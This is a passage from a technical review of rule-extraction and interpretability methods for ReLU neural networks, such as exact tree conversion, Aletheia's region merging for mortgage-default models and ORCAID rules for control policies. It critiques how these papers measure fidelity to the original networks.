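The bounds of the operating envelope are linear inequalities too, so the algorithm can add them to every check. The alarm network from the first section has two tests, "x > 0" and "x > 1". Only three of the four combinations of results can occur, so the tree has three leaves. If the envelope runs from −1 to 0.9, no input can satisfy "x > 1", and two leaves remain. If it runs from 0.2 to 0.9, the tree reduces to one formula, $N(x) = x$. That formula is exact inside those bounds but wrong at x = 2, where it gives 2 and the network gives 0.

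Logemann and Veith's first example is Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a policy drives a car up a hill. Its two inputs have fixed limits, −1.2 to 0.6 for position and −0.07 to 0.07 for velocity, so pruning outside them loses nothing. Even this small policy has regions with labels as high as 40.

Their second example acts on a power grid's voltage. It has ten voltage readings as inputs and two outputs, but its tree has only two nodes, so a person could read it easily. Almost all the simulated observations fall into the region of one node. However, Logemann and Veith restricted the inputs to the box spanning the points that the simulation visited. The readings they plot run from about 1.03 to 1.11 times the nominal voltage, while the permitted band is 0.8 to 1.2. If the envelope is the whole band, the box covers at most a fifth of it for each reading, and at most about one ten-millionth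 for all ten together. Many of the missing combinations may be physically impossible, since the voltages in a grid tend to move together. But a fault could push the grid outside the box, where the two-node tree is not guaranteed to match the network.

Logemann and Veith offer two aids for reading larger trees. The first is the largest box that fits inside each region. Unlike the NASA boxes, which could extend beyond their cells, this box always stays within its region, so a rule that applies the region's formula to the box is sound. However, the box may not cover the whole region. In their two-dimensional illustration, it fills less than 60%.

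The second aid is a graph that links neighbouring regions and shows how much their formulas differ, so that an engineer can look for abrupt changes in control. The difference is calculated as one minus the absolute value of the cosine between the two formulas' coefficients. Taking the absolute value is a mistake for this purpose. If the output is x on one side of a boundary and −x on the other, the response reverses direction, but the calculated difference is zero.

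An exact tree that is too large for people to read may still be useful to software. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) reports that a similar conversion made formal verification up to 21 times faster on Mountain Car and up to twice as fast on CartPole, a pole-balancing problem. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) extends exact conversion to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and to recurrent networks, which process sequences.

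### How the number of regions grows

Pruning can help only so much if the envelope itself contains a huge number of regions. Consider a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of $w$ units. Each unit switches on or off along a line. The $k$-th line crosses at most $k-1$ earlier lines, so they cut it into at most $k$ pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. The total is therefore at most

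$$1 + (1 + 2 + \cdots + w) = 1 + \frac{w(w+1)}{2},$$

or 137 regions for 16 units. Inside each of these regions the second layer's units are again linear in the inputs, so they can draw up to $w$ more lines there. The counts multiply, and three layers of 16 units can have up to 137³, or about 2.6 million, regions. *A simple geometric proof for the benefit of depth in ReLU networks* (2021) uses the simpler bound of $w^2$ per layer, which gives $w^{2d}$ for $d$ layers. With $n$ inputs the bound is of the order of $w^{nd}$, so depth and the number of inputs both appear in the exponent.

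For networks with many inputs, the number of combinations of on/off states can be a tighter limit. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) notes that a network can't have more regions than this, which is $2^{48}$ for 48 units. Some networks do have exponentially many regions. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) includes a proof which implies that with six or more inputs and three layers of 16 units, some choice of weights produces at least $4^{15}$ regions, or about a billion.

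Typical networks are probably much simpler than this. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) finds that a network needs very special weights to come close to the maximum count, and that small random changes to those weights remove most of the regions. On average, the number of regions along a line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of units. But an operating envelope usually has many more dimensions than a line, so one flight path could need few rules even if the space around it needs far more.

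An exact description can therefore be too long to read even for a modest network.

### Explaining one region at a time

Explaining a single decision requires only one region. *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) presents Re3, a method that runs the network on an input, records which units are on, and computes the linear formula for that region. Re3 reproduces each prediction exactly, and the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of layers. It also gives the same explanation every time. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for estimating how much each feature matters, rely on random sampling, so their explanations can change between runs. Over 50 runs on a spam data set, the average correlation between feature rankings from different runs was 0.09 for LIME, 0.51 for SHAP and 1 for Re3.

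Re3 can also show how a data set is spread across a network's regions. Barua and colleagues compared a network with one hidden layer of 8 units to one with three layers of 16, 8 and 4 units.

| Data set | Training regions, one layer | Training regions, three layers | Test regions, three layers | Test regions absent from training, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 12 | 35 | 11 | 2 |
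| Wheat seeds | 26 | 52 | 25 | 8 |
| Phone motion | 66 | 1,226 | 722 | 86 |
| Diabetes survey | 14 | 1,456 | 1,035 | 77 |
| Spam | 195 | 1,981 | 507 | 235 |

These are only the regions that the data reached, so the networks may have many more. The spam test set had about 920 emails, and each of the 235 new regions contained at least one of them, so at least a quarter of the test emails fell in regions that no training email had reached. A combined rule set with one exact rule for each training region would be sound and free of conflicts, but it would not cover those emails.

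The rules hardly generalise for images. On handwritten digits, networks that took the raw pixels as input had between 9,921 and 9,996 regions, nearly one per image. Extracting features with a convolutional network first reduced this to between 3,227 and 6,623, not counting any regions inside the convolutional network, which Barua and colleagues treated as fixed preprocessing.

They also propose using the formula to answer "what if" questions, such as how the output would change if a flower's petals were longer. The answer is exact as long as the changed input stays in the same region. To estimate how far an input can move before it leaves the region, they divide each unit's weighted sum by the length of its weight vector and take the smallest result. On the iris data, with the features rescaled to a common range, the median distance was 0.145 for a two-layer network and 0.109 for the three-layer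 one.

These distances aren't reliable safety margins, though, because only the first layer's distances are measured in the original input space. Suppose the first unit computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(10x)$ and the next computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h-1)$. At x = 0.09 the method gives a distance of 0.09, but the second unit switches on at x = 0.1, only 0.01 away.

### Approximate extraction, layer by layer

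If an exact list is too long, another option is to use the hidden layers as a guide and accept some errors. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, do this with an algorithm called ECLAIRE:

1. Label every training example with the network's own answer.
2. For each hidden layer, fit a decision tree that predicts this label from the layer's activations, and turn the tree into rules.
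3. For each of those rules, fit another tree that predicts from the original inputs whether the rule's condition holds. Keep the branches that predict it does.
4. Pool the rules from all the layers. If several apply to an input, take a majority vote, and if none applies, use a default label.

Earlier methods, such as DeepRED and REM-D, replaced each comparison inside a condition separately and then multiplied out the results, which can take exponential time. ECLAIRE replaces the whole condition at once, so it runs in polynomial time. However, its trees only approximate the network, and no single rule is guaranteed to be sound. Pooling also produces overlapping rules by design, because each layer contributes its own description of the same inputs. A reader who sees only the label that wins the vote cannot see any conflicts between the rules.

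Accuracy and fidelity are easy to confuse here because they are often close, so the table gives both.

| Task | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Rule fidelity | Average number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (synthetic) | 96.6% | 91.8% | 91.4% | 87 |
| Breast cancer subtype | 97.9% | 94.1% | 94.7% | 48 |
| Tumour tissue type | 91.2% | 88.9% | 89.4% | 30 |
| MAGIC (particle physics) | 86.3% | 84.6% | 87.4% | 396 |
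| Letter recognition | 95.0% | 55.7% | 55.7% | 1,219 |

The XOR task has ten inputs between 0 and 1, but only the first two affect the label, which is 1 if exactly one of them rounds to 1. ECLAIRE did better on this task than REM-D, which needed 3,337 rules on average for a fidelity of 88.2%. In the tissue data, 91.3% of the samples belong to one class, so always predicting that class would be more accurate than the rules. On letters, the rules' predictions differ from the network's almost half the time.

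Reporting both measures also lets readers check the numbers. The accuracies of the rules and the network can't differ by more than the share of inputs on which they disagree. For a sixth task, MiniBooNE, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give a network accuracy of 97.9%, a rule accuracy of 91.4% and a fidelity of 94.6%. The accuracies differ by 6.5 points, but the rules and the network disagree on only 5.4% of inputs, so at least one figure must be wrong unless the figures come from different test sets.

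Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, extract a logic program that keeps the rules about hidden units instead of rewriting everything in terms of the inputs. This lets them see which units matter. On a harder version of XOR with three relevant inputs, they used this information to cut a hidden layer from 128 units to 10 with almost no change in accuracy. Like ECLAIRE, their system counts votes when its rules support different classes, and it uses the rules' confidence to break ties. They describe their results as more consistent than ECLAIRE's, meaning that accuracy varied less between test groups, not that the rules have fewer conflicts.

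On the original XOR task, Trieu and Son's best rules were 94.0% accurate, compared with 91.8% in ECLAIRE's own experiments on a different network. Trieu and Son also claim high fidelity, but they define it by comparing the rules' accuracy with the network's. If a network and a rule set were each right 90% of the time, that would then count as perfect fidelity, even if they disagreed on 20% of inputs.

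The network behind their best rules was 96.3% accurate. As with Elsarrar's flower results, the two accuracies give only a range for how often the rules and the network agree, here 90.3% to 97.7%. ECLAIRE's measured fidelity of 91.4% falls inside this range, so the comparison doesn't show which method's rules are more faithful. On the harder version, the best rules were 83.4% accurate and the network 91.9%, so they agreed on between 75.3% and 91.5% of cases.

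## A home-lending network: merging regions with similar linear models

Giving every region its own exact rule soon produces too many rules to read, although many may be nearly the same. Sudjianto and colleagues' toolkit, Aletheia, groups regions with similar linear formulas and fits one new formula to each group. On a network that predicts mortgage defaults, it reduced 62 regions to three and seemed to improve the predictions. But nobody checked whether the three new formulas make the same predictions as the network.

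Banks have a practical reason to want such formulas. In *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, Sudjianto and Zhang (2021) explain that a regulated lender has to show that its model's effects match business knowledge, for example that a lower credit score should mean a higher probability of default.

### Regions with hardly any data

The network has two hidden layers of five units each. Its 55 inputs include the borrower's credit score and the ratio of the loan to the home's value. Only about 1% of the original cases were defaults, so Sudjianto and colleagues balanced the data to make half the cases defaults.

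Aletheia runs the training cases through the network and records which of the ten hidden units are on for each case. Of the 1,024 possible on/off combinations, 62 occurred. The cases that share a combination form a region, and for each region Aletheia computes the network's exact formula and two AUC scores. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter ranks above a randomly chosen non-defaulter. The local score tests the formula on the cases in its region, and the global score tests it on all the training cases.

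Fourteen of the 62 regions contained either a single case or only one class. The largest region held 2,303 cases, about 35% of the total. The 16 largest together held about 91%, leaving an average of 13 cases in each of the other 46. Larger networks can fragment the data much more. A network with four layers of 40 units, trained on credit applications from the scoring company FICO, had 7,423 regions for about 7,900 training cases, and 98.2% of those regions contained a single case or a single class.

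Sudjianto and colleagues question whether the formulas in such small regions are reliable and say the regions are usually redundant. Their concern about the data is fair, since one borrower is too few to tell whether the network is right in that region. But the formula is still exactly what the network computes there, so it shows how the network would score the next borrower in the same region.

The global scores are better evidence of redundancy. The largest region's formula had an AUC of 0.834 when applied to every training case, compared with 0.848 for the whole network.

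### How the merging works

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Average the training cases in each region to find its centre, and link each region to the regions with the nearest centres.
2. Group linked regions with similar formulas. The difference between two formulas is the Euclidean distance between their lists of coefficients, including the intercepts.
3. Absorb any group with too few cases (the suggested threshold is 30) into a nearby large group.
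4. Fit a new linear or logistic regression to the true outcomes in each group, usually with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small.

The user can choose the number of groups by trial. The example code in the published package, SelfExplainML's *Aletheia* (2020), tries values from 1 to 20 and keeps the one with the highest AUC on held-out outcomes.

The network's own formulas matter only in step 2. Step 3 has no limit on how different the absorbed formula can be. Step 4 and the number of groups chosen depend on what borrowers did rather than what the network predicted.

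For the home-lending network, the result was three groups:

| Merged region | Training cases | Share that defaulted | Local AUC | Global AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle credit quality | 5,602 | 46.0% | 0.831 | 0.854 |
| Low credit quality | 747 | 90.4% | 0.680 | 0.584 |
| High credit quality | 219 | 14.6% | 0.987 | 0.736 |

The first group contains about 85% of the cases, and credit score and loan-to-value ratio matter most there. The borrower's current delinquency status matters most in the low-quality group, and whether the loan dates from before or after the financial crisis matters most in the high-quality group. Sudjianto and colleagues find these patterns consistent with business intuition. But the patterns come from regressions on the borrowers' outcomes, so they describe borrowers and may not describe how the network weighs the same factors. The local AUC of 0.987 is also somewhat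 suspect, because that regression fitted up to 55 coefficients to a group with only about 32 defaults.

### Why a higher AUC is not evidence of faithfulness

On the test data, the merged model had an AUC of 0.8388 and the network 0.8316. Sudjianto and colleagues conclude that most of the network's regions are redundant and that three formulas can replace them. It is plausible that the three formulas predict defaults as well as the network does, but it doesn't follow that they accurately describe how the network makes its predictions.

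AUC depends only on how a model ranks each defaulter against each non-defaulter, so two models with different AUCs must rank some of these pairs differently. As with the accuracies of Elsarrar's rules and network, we can only infer a range for the disagreement, from 0.72% to 33% of pairs.

Equal AUC scores wouldn't have shown that the merged model agrees with the network, either. Suppose the network gives a defaulter a 60% probability of default and a non-defaulter 40%, while the merged model gives them 30% and 20%. Both models have a perfect AUC on this pair, but a lender who refuses loans above 50% would refuse the defaulter using the network and approve them using the merged model.

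Neither paper measures agreement with the network. An analyst could have done this with little effort by scoring the same test loans with both models and reporting the average and largest differences. Fitting step 4 to the network's output instead of the true outcomes would have made the new formulas describe the network better.

Even the improvement in AUC is uncertain. Both papers report the network's test AUC as 84.29% in the text but 0.8316 in their comparison tables. If 84.29% is correct, merging made the predictions slightly worse.

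Results on other data sets are also mixed. Over 100 repetitions, merging improved the average test score on the FICO data but worsened it on the other three. Sudjianto and colleagues describe the results on those three as still close to the network's, but this is too favorable for one of them, a synthetic wave, where merging raised the average squared error by 48%. In their FICO example, all 7,423 regions merged into one, and they conclude that a logistic regression is enough for this data set. By Zhou's distinction, this result is useful to someone who wants a readable classifier, but it doesn't show that the network itself behaves like a logistic regression.

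Zhao, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, used Aletheia in the same way on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses. They merged the six regions of a network's classifying layers into one, then trained a new model with a single linear layer to confirm that one linear model was enough. It classified 90.84% of test reviews correctly, compared with 90.67% for the network. Again, they compared the models' accuracy but not whether the models gave the same answer for each review.

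The paper's own results suggest a more faithful option, which is to apply the exact formula of the network's largest region unchanged to every review. This was also 90.67% accurate on the 10,000 test reviews. The formula is exact for the 4,755 reviews in its own region, while a refitted formula may not be exact for any review. It would have been easy to count how often the largest region's formula gave the network's answer on the remaining reviews.

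Cheng, Na and Li (2026) make the same inference in *REALM*. They train a shallow network to imitate a deep one, group the shallow network's regions by their on/off patterns, and fit a linear model to the true labels in each group. They cite the resulting model's strong predictive performance as evidence that the shallow network is approximately linear within each group. But the linear models could predict the labels well even if the network's output within a group were far from linear.

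### Similar formulas, different outputs

Measuring agreement matters because similar coefficients don't guarantee similar outputs. The formulas 2x and 2x + 3 have the same slope, but their outputs always differ by 3. Two regions that share a boundary can't differ in this way, because a ReLU network's output has no jumps. But step 1 links regions by the distance between their centres, whether or not they touch, so a narrow, steep region could lie between two linked regions.

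Aletheia reduces this risk by including the intercept in its distance, but the distance ignores the size of the inputs. Suppose two formulas multiply the credit score by 0.010 and 0.012 and are otherwise identical. The distance between them is small, but at a score of 700 their outputs differ by 1.4. The outputs are the log-odds of default, so this difference is enough to raise a predicted probability of default from 50% to 80%. Rescaling the inputs first reduces this problem.

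Refitting can also create jumps where the network has none. Let x be a measure of a borrower's risk between 0 and 4, and let the network's score be

$$N(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-3).$$

The network has four regions. By Aletheia's distance, the first and second regions are the most similar neighbours, followed by the third and fourth. The last column gives the least-squares line fitted to the network's output in each merged pair.

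| x | Network's formula | Formula after merging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 3x | 2.5x + 0.25 |
| 1 to 2 | 2x + 1 | 2.5x + 0.25 |
| 2 to 3 | 5 | 0.5x + 3.75 |
| 3 to 4 | x + 2 | 0.5x + 3.75 |

The network's score is 5 at x = 2. The merged score reaches 5.25 just below that point and drops to 4.75 just above it, although the network's score never falls as risk rises.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone who scores above 4.9. At x = 1.9 the network's score is 4.8 and the merged score is 5.0, while at x = 2.1 the network's score is 5.0 and the merged score is 4.8. With the merged model, the lender therefore refuses the safer borrower and accepts the riskier one. Both merged formulas have positive slopes, so the fault appears only when they are compared at the boundary. Refitting to true outcomes, as Aletheia does, can produce larger jumps because the new formulas are not fitted to the network's output.

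### Deciding which formula applies

Sudjianto and Zhang keep the original network to determine which of the merged model's three formulas applies to a given loan. They run the network on the loan, note which units are on, and use a lookup table to find the merged region for that combination. The merged regions therefore stay disjoint, like the activation regions they consist of, and the formulas cannot conflict.

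The drawback is that the regions have no readable conditions. Up to ten inequalities define each original region, each inequality may involve all 55 inputs, and a merged region may join dozens of these regions. A reader can't use "high credit quality" to place a new loan in a group, because the phrase only describes the loans that ended up there. A rule like "if the network assigns this loan to region 2, use this formula" still requires the network.

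A new loan may also produce a combination that is missing from the table. Aletheia then treats the loan as the centre of its own region and looks for the nearest known regions. This gives only a guess, even though the network's exact formula for that combination would be easy to compute.

Cheng and colleagues address readability by training a logistic regression, called an explanatory gate, to predict an input's group from its features. In their basic version, the gate only approximates the real assignment and can differ from it. They also test a version in which the gate assigns the group, so the readable condition is the one the model uses, and they report comparable performance. The gate makes the surrogate easier to read but no closer to the original network.

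### Replacing the network with a smaller one

Sudjianto and colleagues also offer a "flattened" version, which replaces the original network with a new one that has one hidden layer and one unit for each merged region. The units' starting weights come from the merged formulas, the output weights come from a regression, and further training adjusts the network. For home lending, the flattened network had three hidden units, a training AUC of 0.8538 and a test AUC of 0.8368.

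Average test scores over the 100 repetitions show that the merged formulas are a good starting point. The last column gives the scores for networks of the same size that started from random weights.

| Data set and measure | Original | Merged | Flattened | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic wave (squared error) | 0.0486 | 0.0721 | 0.0839 | 0.3351 |
| Synthetic circles (AUC) | 0.9174 | 0.8720 | 0.8845 | 0.8280 |
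| Boston house prices (squared error) | 0.0074 | 0.0079 | 0.0087 | 0.0132 |
| FICO credit (AUC) | 0.8002 | 0.8050 | 0.7962 | 0.7545 |

A flattened network has no jumps, because it is a ReLU network. With three hidden units it has at most eight regions, so a person could write out all its exact formulas. But these regions differ from the merged ones, because each unit switches on wherever its own formula is positive, regardless of the boundaries in the lookup table. The further training also changes the formulas. The flattened network is easier to explain than the original, but its formulas describe only the flattened network.

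Other methods simplify the original network directly. *The Self-Simplifying Machine* (2020) deletes hidden units, which merges pairs of similar regions into a rough average of each pair. To make networks faster to use inside optimisation problems, *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) removes units that are almost always off, merges units that tend to switch on together, and makes units that are almost always on permanently active. In a chemical engineering problem, this method cut computing time by 40% to 50% and gave solutions within 1% of the reference. This result is some evidence about the solutions the optimiser reached, but it doesn't bound the error elsewhere in the input space.

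A bank that hasn't yet chosen its network can avoid merging by training one with fewer regions. PiML's *ReLU Neural Network*, the documentation for a later toolbox that includes most of Aletheia's functions, recommends penalizing large weights during training to do this. Zhao and colleagues found that a small penalty cut the number of regions on the Yelp data from 621 to 25. The stronger penalty they chose left the six regions they later merged, while accuracy stayed at about 90.7%. Before the merger, each of the six formulas was exact for the network they had trained. Because the penalty produces a different network, it cannot explain one already in use.

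## Control policies: merging regions under an error limit

Aletheia sets no limit on how far a merged formula can stray from the network's output. A newer method, *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026), also merges regions and refits their formulas, but it compares each new formula with the network before accepting the merge. It is designed for control policies, which choose an action from a system's current state. The policies in the paper are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximise a total reward called the return. Their actions are continuous, such as how hard to push a car.

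ORCAID's rules cannot conflict, and some rule applies in every state. But the limit is on the average error over sampled states, so a merged rule can meet it even if the rule is badly wrong in a small region.

### Errors that change the next input

In control, each action helps determine the next state, so a surrogate's error can take the system to states that nobody has sampled, whereas an error on one mortgage application doesn't affect the next. Suppose a controller must keep a position x near zero, and an action a changes the position to x + a. The network outputs a = −0.5x, which halves the distance to zero at every step, so all the recorded positions are within 0.01 of zero. On those positions, the rule a = 0.1x never differs from the network's action by more than 0.006. But if the rule controls the system, the distance grows by 10% at every step. Starting from 0.01, it passes 1 after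 49 steps, and the rule's action then differs from the network's by more than 0.6.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how an imitator's mistakes can compound. If it makes a mistake with probability ε in the states its teacher visits, it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over T steps, because one early mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where it keeps making more. For 200 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is 40 mistakes, compared with Tε = 0.2 if mistakes did not compound.

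Continuous actions can make this worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps even if the system is stable, but that teacher data with good coverage avoid the problem.

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train the imitator on states that the teacher visits.
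2. Let the imitator control the system, and record the states it reaches.
3. Label those states with the teacher's actions.
4. Add them to the data, retrain and repeat.

The number of mistakes then grows in proportion to T instead of T², as long as the imitator can learn to make few mistakes on the collected data. This guarantee covers only the part of the operating envelope that the imitator itself visits.

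*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, which adapts DAgger to extract decision trees from policies. The trees are axis-aligned, meaning that every test compares one variable with a constant. VIPER gives more weight to states where the worst action would lose the most reward. In Pong, it produced a 769-node tree with a perfect score, while DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes. Axis-aligned trees can still become large, because they approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase of small steps.

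### How ORCAID builds its rules

ORCAID uses slanted splits and gives each region a linear formula for the action:

1. Run the policy, record the states it visits, and scale every continuous variable to run from 0 to 1. Group the states into clusters so that the most common ones don't dominate.
2. Create new states by picking cluster centres at random and adding noise to their continuous variables. Record the network's action in each new state.
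3. Grow a tree whose splits can be linear inequalities in several variables. To find a split, try random ones first, then improve the best if its error is too high. The error comes from fitting a linear regression on each side.
4. Stop splitting a region if the tree has reached its maximum depth, the region has too few samples, or a single linear formula already fits well enough. Drop variables that hardly matter from the formula.
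5. Merge adjacent regions that can share a formula, and simplify their conditions.
6. Let the rules control the system, collect states where they disagree strongly with the network, and retrain.

Unlike the exact trees that Logemann and Veith compute from a policy's weights, this procedure never looks inside the network.

The merging step joins the conditions of two regions with "or", which gives their exact union. ORCAID then shortens the result with a standard method for simplifying logical formulas, so that "(c0 and c1) or (c0 and not c1)", for example, becomes "c0". Simplifying doesn't move any state to a different region, so any error that merging adds must come from the new action formulas.

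### What the merging tests guarantee

For each pair of adjacent regions, ORCAID fits one formula to the samples from both. It accepts the merge if any one of three conditions holds:

- **Global bound:** the mean squared error over both regions together is below a threshold τ.
- **Local bound:** the mean squared error in each region separately is below τ.
- **Relative bound:** the error in each region is less than 5% higher than it was with that region's original formula.

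The local bound never affects the outcome, although it looks like the strictest of these. If the average error is below τ in both regions, it is also below τ over their union, so the merge would have passed the global test anyway.

The global test can accept a merged rule that fits a small region badly if the other region is large. In Mountain Car, actions run from −1 (full push left) to 1 (full push right). The tree stops splitting when the error is below 0.05, and τ is twice that, or 0.1. Suppose the network pushes right with force 0.6 while a variable x is between 0 and 0.95, then switches to pushing left with force 0.6 between 0.95 and 1. If the samples are evenly spread, the best single line has a mean squared error of 0.059. This is above the tree's limit, so the tree splits the region at 0.95, but it is below τ, so the global test merges the two parts again. At x = 0.975, the merged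 rule pushes right with force 0.38, although the network pushes left.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues set τ above the tree's limit so that the tree can make fine splits first and the merging step can combine the resulting regions more flexibly. However, merging can undo splits that the tree needed to meet its limit.

The relative test protects small regions, but its effect over several merges depends on what "original" means, which the published description leaves unclear. The increase in error can't build up if each new formula has to stay within 5% of the errors of the formulas in the tree's leaves, but it can if the comparison is with the formulas from just before the latest merge. A tree of depth 4 has up to 16 leaves, and if one of them absorbed the other 15 one at a time, the second version of the test would allow its error to grow by a factor of 1.05¹⁵, or about 2.1. The threshold τ wouldn't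 stop this growth, because a merge only has to pass one test.

None of the tests limits the largest error, even on the sampled states. For Mountain Car, a mean squared error of 0.1 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.32, or 16% of the action range.

### Two rules for Mountain Car

The car in Mountain Car has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed for the hill. ORCAID's example starts with a tree of depth 3 and merges its leaves into two rules, where x is the car's position and v its velocity:

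- if c0 or c2 or c3 holds, the action is 0.8x + 0.4;
- if none of them holds, the action is 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9.

The symbols c0, c2 and c3 stand for linear inequalities in position and velocity. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues count 16 coefficients and conditions in this model and report that it performs as well as the network.

If x and v are on ORCAID's scale from 0 to 1, the first formula is always positive and the second always negative. The rules then amount to pushing right in one region and left in the other, which is easy to read.

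The two rules cannot conflict, because the second condition is the negation of the first. Larger ORCAID models have the same property, since each leaf of the tree belongs to only one merged region.

For the same reason, exactly one rule applies to every possible state, so coverage is 100%. But this includes states far from any sample, where the rule extends its linear formula. The NASA boxes left a gap where there were no data, whereas ORCAID's rules produce an output there with no indication that it is a guess.

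Even with no conflicts or gaps, the printed formulas must be wrong near the border between the regions. On the border they differ by 0.2x + 0.5v + 1.3, which is at least 1.3. The network's output is continuous, so beside each point on the border at least one rule must be wrong by about 0.65 or more. If the network switches direction sharply, this error may affect only a very thin strip, and the car may cross it too quickly for the error to matter. Whether or not it matters, the error will barely change an average over samples.

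### How far the samples reach

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues don't say how they chose their test states, but all the sampling they describe starts from states that the network or the rules visited. They rejected random sampling of the whole state space because it scales poorly with the number of variables.

How far the samples reach beyond the visited states depends on the task. Mountain Car has two variables, and samples drawn around four cluster centres with a noise level of 0.15 cover much of the space. Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, has 17 variables, 6,000 centres and a noise level of only 0.01. About 95% of its initial samples lie within 0.03 of their centre on every variable. Boxes extending that far around all the centres would fill at most one part in $10^{17}$ of the scaled state space. Most of the states outside them are probably impossible for the robot, but some may be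 reachable after a push or a fault.

Adding noise is still sensible. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also proposes changing how the data are collected to reduce compounding errors, citing evidence that a different learning procedure cannot prevent them.

ORCAID's version of DAgger reaches more states by letting the rules control the system, but it ignores many of the errors this reveals. It adds a state to the data only if the squared difference between the two actions is more than half the range of actions. In Mountain Car, the difference has to exceed 1. If the network pushes right with force 0.4 and the rules push left with force 0.4, the loop leaves that state out. The loop stops when no disagreement exceeds the threshold, or when retraining lowers the return. It can therefore end with the rules and the network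 still pushing in opposite directions in some of the states it visited.

### Results on nine tasks

The evaluation compared ORCAID with ordinary decision trees, RuleFit and Cubist, all of which also used DAgger. Cubist produces rules with single-variable conditions and linear formulas, while RuleFit adds rules to one overall linear model. The decision trees were roughly VIPER without its weights.

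Each cell below gives the return as a percentage of the network's, the mean squared error against the network's actions (multiplied by 1,000), and the model's size, which is based on the number of coefficients and conditions. The figures are averages over nine runs, and errors are comparable only within a task.

| Task | ORCAID | Cubist | Decision tree | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98% / 17 / 24 | 97% / 22 / 49 | 99% / 20 / 185 | 82% / 36 / 61 |
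| Pendulum | 92% / 24 / 59 | 95% / 21 / 250 | 93% / 37 / 1,625 | 60% / 104 / 43 |
| Lunar Lander | 90% / 71 / 316 | 88% / 64 / 1,161 | 39% / 102 / 4,099 | 79% / 100 / 137 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84% / 15 / 19 | 82% / 8 / 27 | 85% / 7 / 848 | 78% / 13 / 61 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103% / 12 / 146 | 69% / 12 / 1,595 | 5% / 42 / 4,147 | 7% / 43 / 94 |
| Reacher | 80% / 3 / 457 | 81% / 2 / 4,820 | 56% / 7 / 3,328 | 42% / 8 / 212 |
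| Swimmer | 90% / 59 / 62 | 101% / 36 / 2,761 | 95% / 58 / 2,384 | 87% / 65 / 109 |
| Hopper | 89% / 51 / 720 | 86% / 46 / 850 | 17% / 56 / 4,238 | 85% / 77 / 287 |
| Half Cheetah | 78% / 51 / 3,215 | 85% / 42 / 7,500 | 47% / 72 / 6,032 | 46% / 81 / 721 |

ORCAID's models were smaller than both Cubist's models and the decision trees on every task, often by a factor of ten or more, and usually earned a similar or better return. However, its Half Cheetah model still contains 3,215 numbers, which is far too many for a person to take in.

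Lopez-Miguel and colleagues' claim that ORCAID represents the policies more accurately than the baselines is weaker. ORCAID was more accurate than decision trees and RuleFit on most tasks, but Cubist had a lower error than ORCAID on seven of the nine tasks and the same error on another.

They also tested the method on Pendulum and Swimmer with parts removed. Without merging and simplification, the models at the chosen depths grew from 59 to 69 for Pendulum and from 62 to 78 for Swimmer, while the return fell by two points on Pendulum and one on Swimmer. Removing DAgger made no difference to the return on Pendulum but cut it from 90% to 72% on Swimmer. They report only return and size for these tests, so we don't know how much merging changed the error against the network and can't tell what the error limit achieved.

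### Why equal return does not mean equal behaviour

Return and fidelity track each other poorly in the table. On Inverted Double Pendulum, ORCAID and Cubist had the same error, but ORCAID earned 103% of the network's return and Cubist 69%. On Hopper, the decision tree was closer to the network's actions than RuleFit was, yet it earned only 17% of the network's return, compared with RuleFit's 85%. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues explain that small deviations can compound and lead to different trajectories. ORCAID's 103% is also evidence that its rules behaved differently from the network, since rules that always chose the network's actions would earn the same return apart from chance.

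Return and agreement can rank two policies in opposite orders. Bastani and colleagues show this with a corridor in which the best policy goes left, then turns down just before the end to collect a large reward. A policy that always goes left agrees with the best policy everywhere except at that turn, but earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere, but collects a nearly equal reward at the other end.

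In video games, too, how often an extracted model agrees with its network can be a poor guide to how well it plays. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a logistic regression for Ms. Pac-Man that chose the network's action 82.9% of the time but performed poorly. A decision tree for Road Runner agreed with its network only 54.7% of the time but scored higher than the network. A sensible response is to report both agreement and score, as *ReShap* (2026) does for every game and training algorithm it tests.

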